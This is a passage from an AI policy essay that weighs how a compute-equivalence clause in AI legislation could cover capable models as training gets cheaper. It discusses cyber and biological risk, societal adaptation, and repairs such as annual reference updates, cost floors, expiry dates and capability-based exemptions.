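This evidence supports a compute-equivalence clause less than it may seem to. A clause in California or the EU could not have recalled the weights that DeepSeek had already published, and it would not have stopped the resellers. Much of the model's capability also came from the surrounding software, which gave it tools and managed its memory, so a regulator who tested the model alone might have judged it too weak to cover. Patching a flaw protects against every model that exploits it, including models from developers whom no law can reach. For these attacks, at least, better security looks more useful than covering more developers.

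Better security may take years, however. The NCSC's David Chismon argued in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). A defender's tool lacks the clear signal that an attacker's tool gets when a break-in works, and because it acts on live systems, a mistake can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each action. Johnson mentions recent outages in the United States that seem partly due to the rush to patch flaws found by AI, so adaptation can itself cause disruption.

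There is also progress. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC chief executive Richard Horne says that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears away the brush that made it dangerous. If he is right, *a* will be below 1 for a while and well above it later, so no constant rate of decline would suit both periods.

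### Harms that are harder to defend against

In biology, though, a large developer's lead may be little help to defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. Society can still adapt by controlling things that an attacker needs besides the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests, and governments can restrict some laboratory equipment. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, but a gap in them could be disastrous in a way that a late software patch usually isn't.

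The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Regulators also lack an accepted way to measure these efforts. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes first defining the outcome of interest, such as resilience to a predicted shock, and then identifying the capacities likely to affect it. That requires a theory of how each kind of shock would happen, which other researchers are still working out. Such a framework might eventually help an official estimate *a* for one kind of harm, but it cannot yet.

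At a given level of capability, the risk of cyberattacks may become tolerable several years before the risk of biological attacks does, but a clause with a single reference for general performance has to treat both the same way. Better drafting can't remove this problem, and a raw compute threshold shares it.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest change would be to update the reference every year, so that the clause compared models with one trained on 10^26 operations in 2025, then in 2026, and so on. The compute needed to trigger the clause would then stay at about 10^26 operations, and the 2028 model would not be covered. Bernardi and colleagues think that rules based on relative performance may remain more feasible than absolute ones, provided that society also adapts. But each update would release some models because of their age, whether or not anyone had shown them to be safe.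 Officials could instead update the reference only after finding that the old level was harmless or well defended against. That would be closer to Heim and Koessler's advice, but GAO's long dispute over the computer thresholds shows how weak the evidence for such findings can be.

A cost floor would protect small developers more reliably. The blog Inside Global Tech describes the $100 million floor in SB 1047's final text as designed to exclude small companies' models. A lower floor would preserve more of the clause's reach at first, but not for long. In the four-year example, the cost of matching the reference falls below $10 million in late summer 2026 and below $1 million in spring 2028. With a $10 million floor, a developer at the end of 2028 could match a 2024 model trained with 2.3 × 10^27 operations, 23 times the reference, without being covered.

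An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the clause, but they would have to choose the date without knowing how fast training will improve. If the clause lasted five years, matching the reference on its last day would cost about $110,000 at g = 3 and about $270 at g = 10. At g = 10, the clause would have covered hobbyists well before it lapsed. Legislators could avoid guessing a date by ending the clause when required compute falls below a stated amount, such as 10^24 operations. Someone would then have to measure required compute, and current estimates differ enough to move the date by several years. Either way, the clause might lapse just when a capability had become cheap and defences against it were still poor.

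The exemption in SB 1047's spring text dealt with harmless models more directly, and Mowshowitz thought it did an excellent job. Its main weakness is that it depends on how legislators define a hazardous capability and how well the first developer tests for it. Greenblatt thought the bill's bar was probably too low, and that banning the open release of models just above it might do more harm than good. He tentatively proposed covering models with more than a 10 percent chance of, for instance, doubling the effectiveness of skilled cyberattack teams or enabling a small team to kill over a million people. A higher bar would exempt more small developers, but also models that could help cause serious harm on a smaller scale.

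Exempting models from the clause once equally capable ones are openly available would answer the objection about easily replaced models, but it would also let the least careful developer in the world set the standard for everyone else. A model evaluator who commented on Mowshowitz's post saw a similar danger in judging a model's harm against what people can already do with other models. The evaluator was fairly confident that some open-weight models already gave bad actors at least a little help. If each new model only had to be no worse than the last one allowed, the standard might never block any model. It would be safer to let developers stop guarding a model's weights once an equally capable model was available, but still require them to run tests and report incidents.

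Legislators could also keep small developers covered but require less of them, as California does for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The developer of the 2028 model might only have to register it, submit it for a free government test and report serious incidents. This would reduce the burden on small developers but would not address the problem of anonymous ones. Taxpayers would also have to pay for the tests, at $10 million a year for 500 models at $20,000 each. Revenue is also a poor measure of a developer's means, because a well-funded institute may sell nothing.

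Case-by-case designation, the EU's approach, can consider everything that an automatic rule ignores, including how well society has adapted to a particular harm. But it leaves developers uncertain, and decisions usually come after people have downloaded the model. Heim and Koessler suggest using compute as a first filter and closer evaluation to decide what a developer must do. If the EU required notice of any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, the Commission would hear about the 2028 model in time to test it before release. But officials would also receive many notices about harmless models, and they would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch equally capable models trained with less compute.
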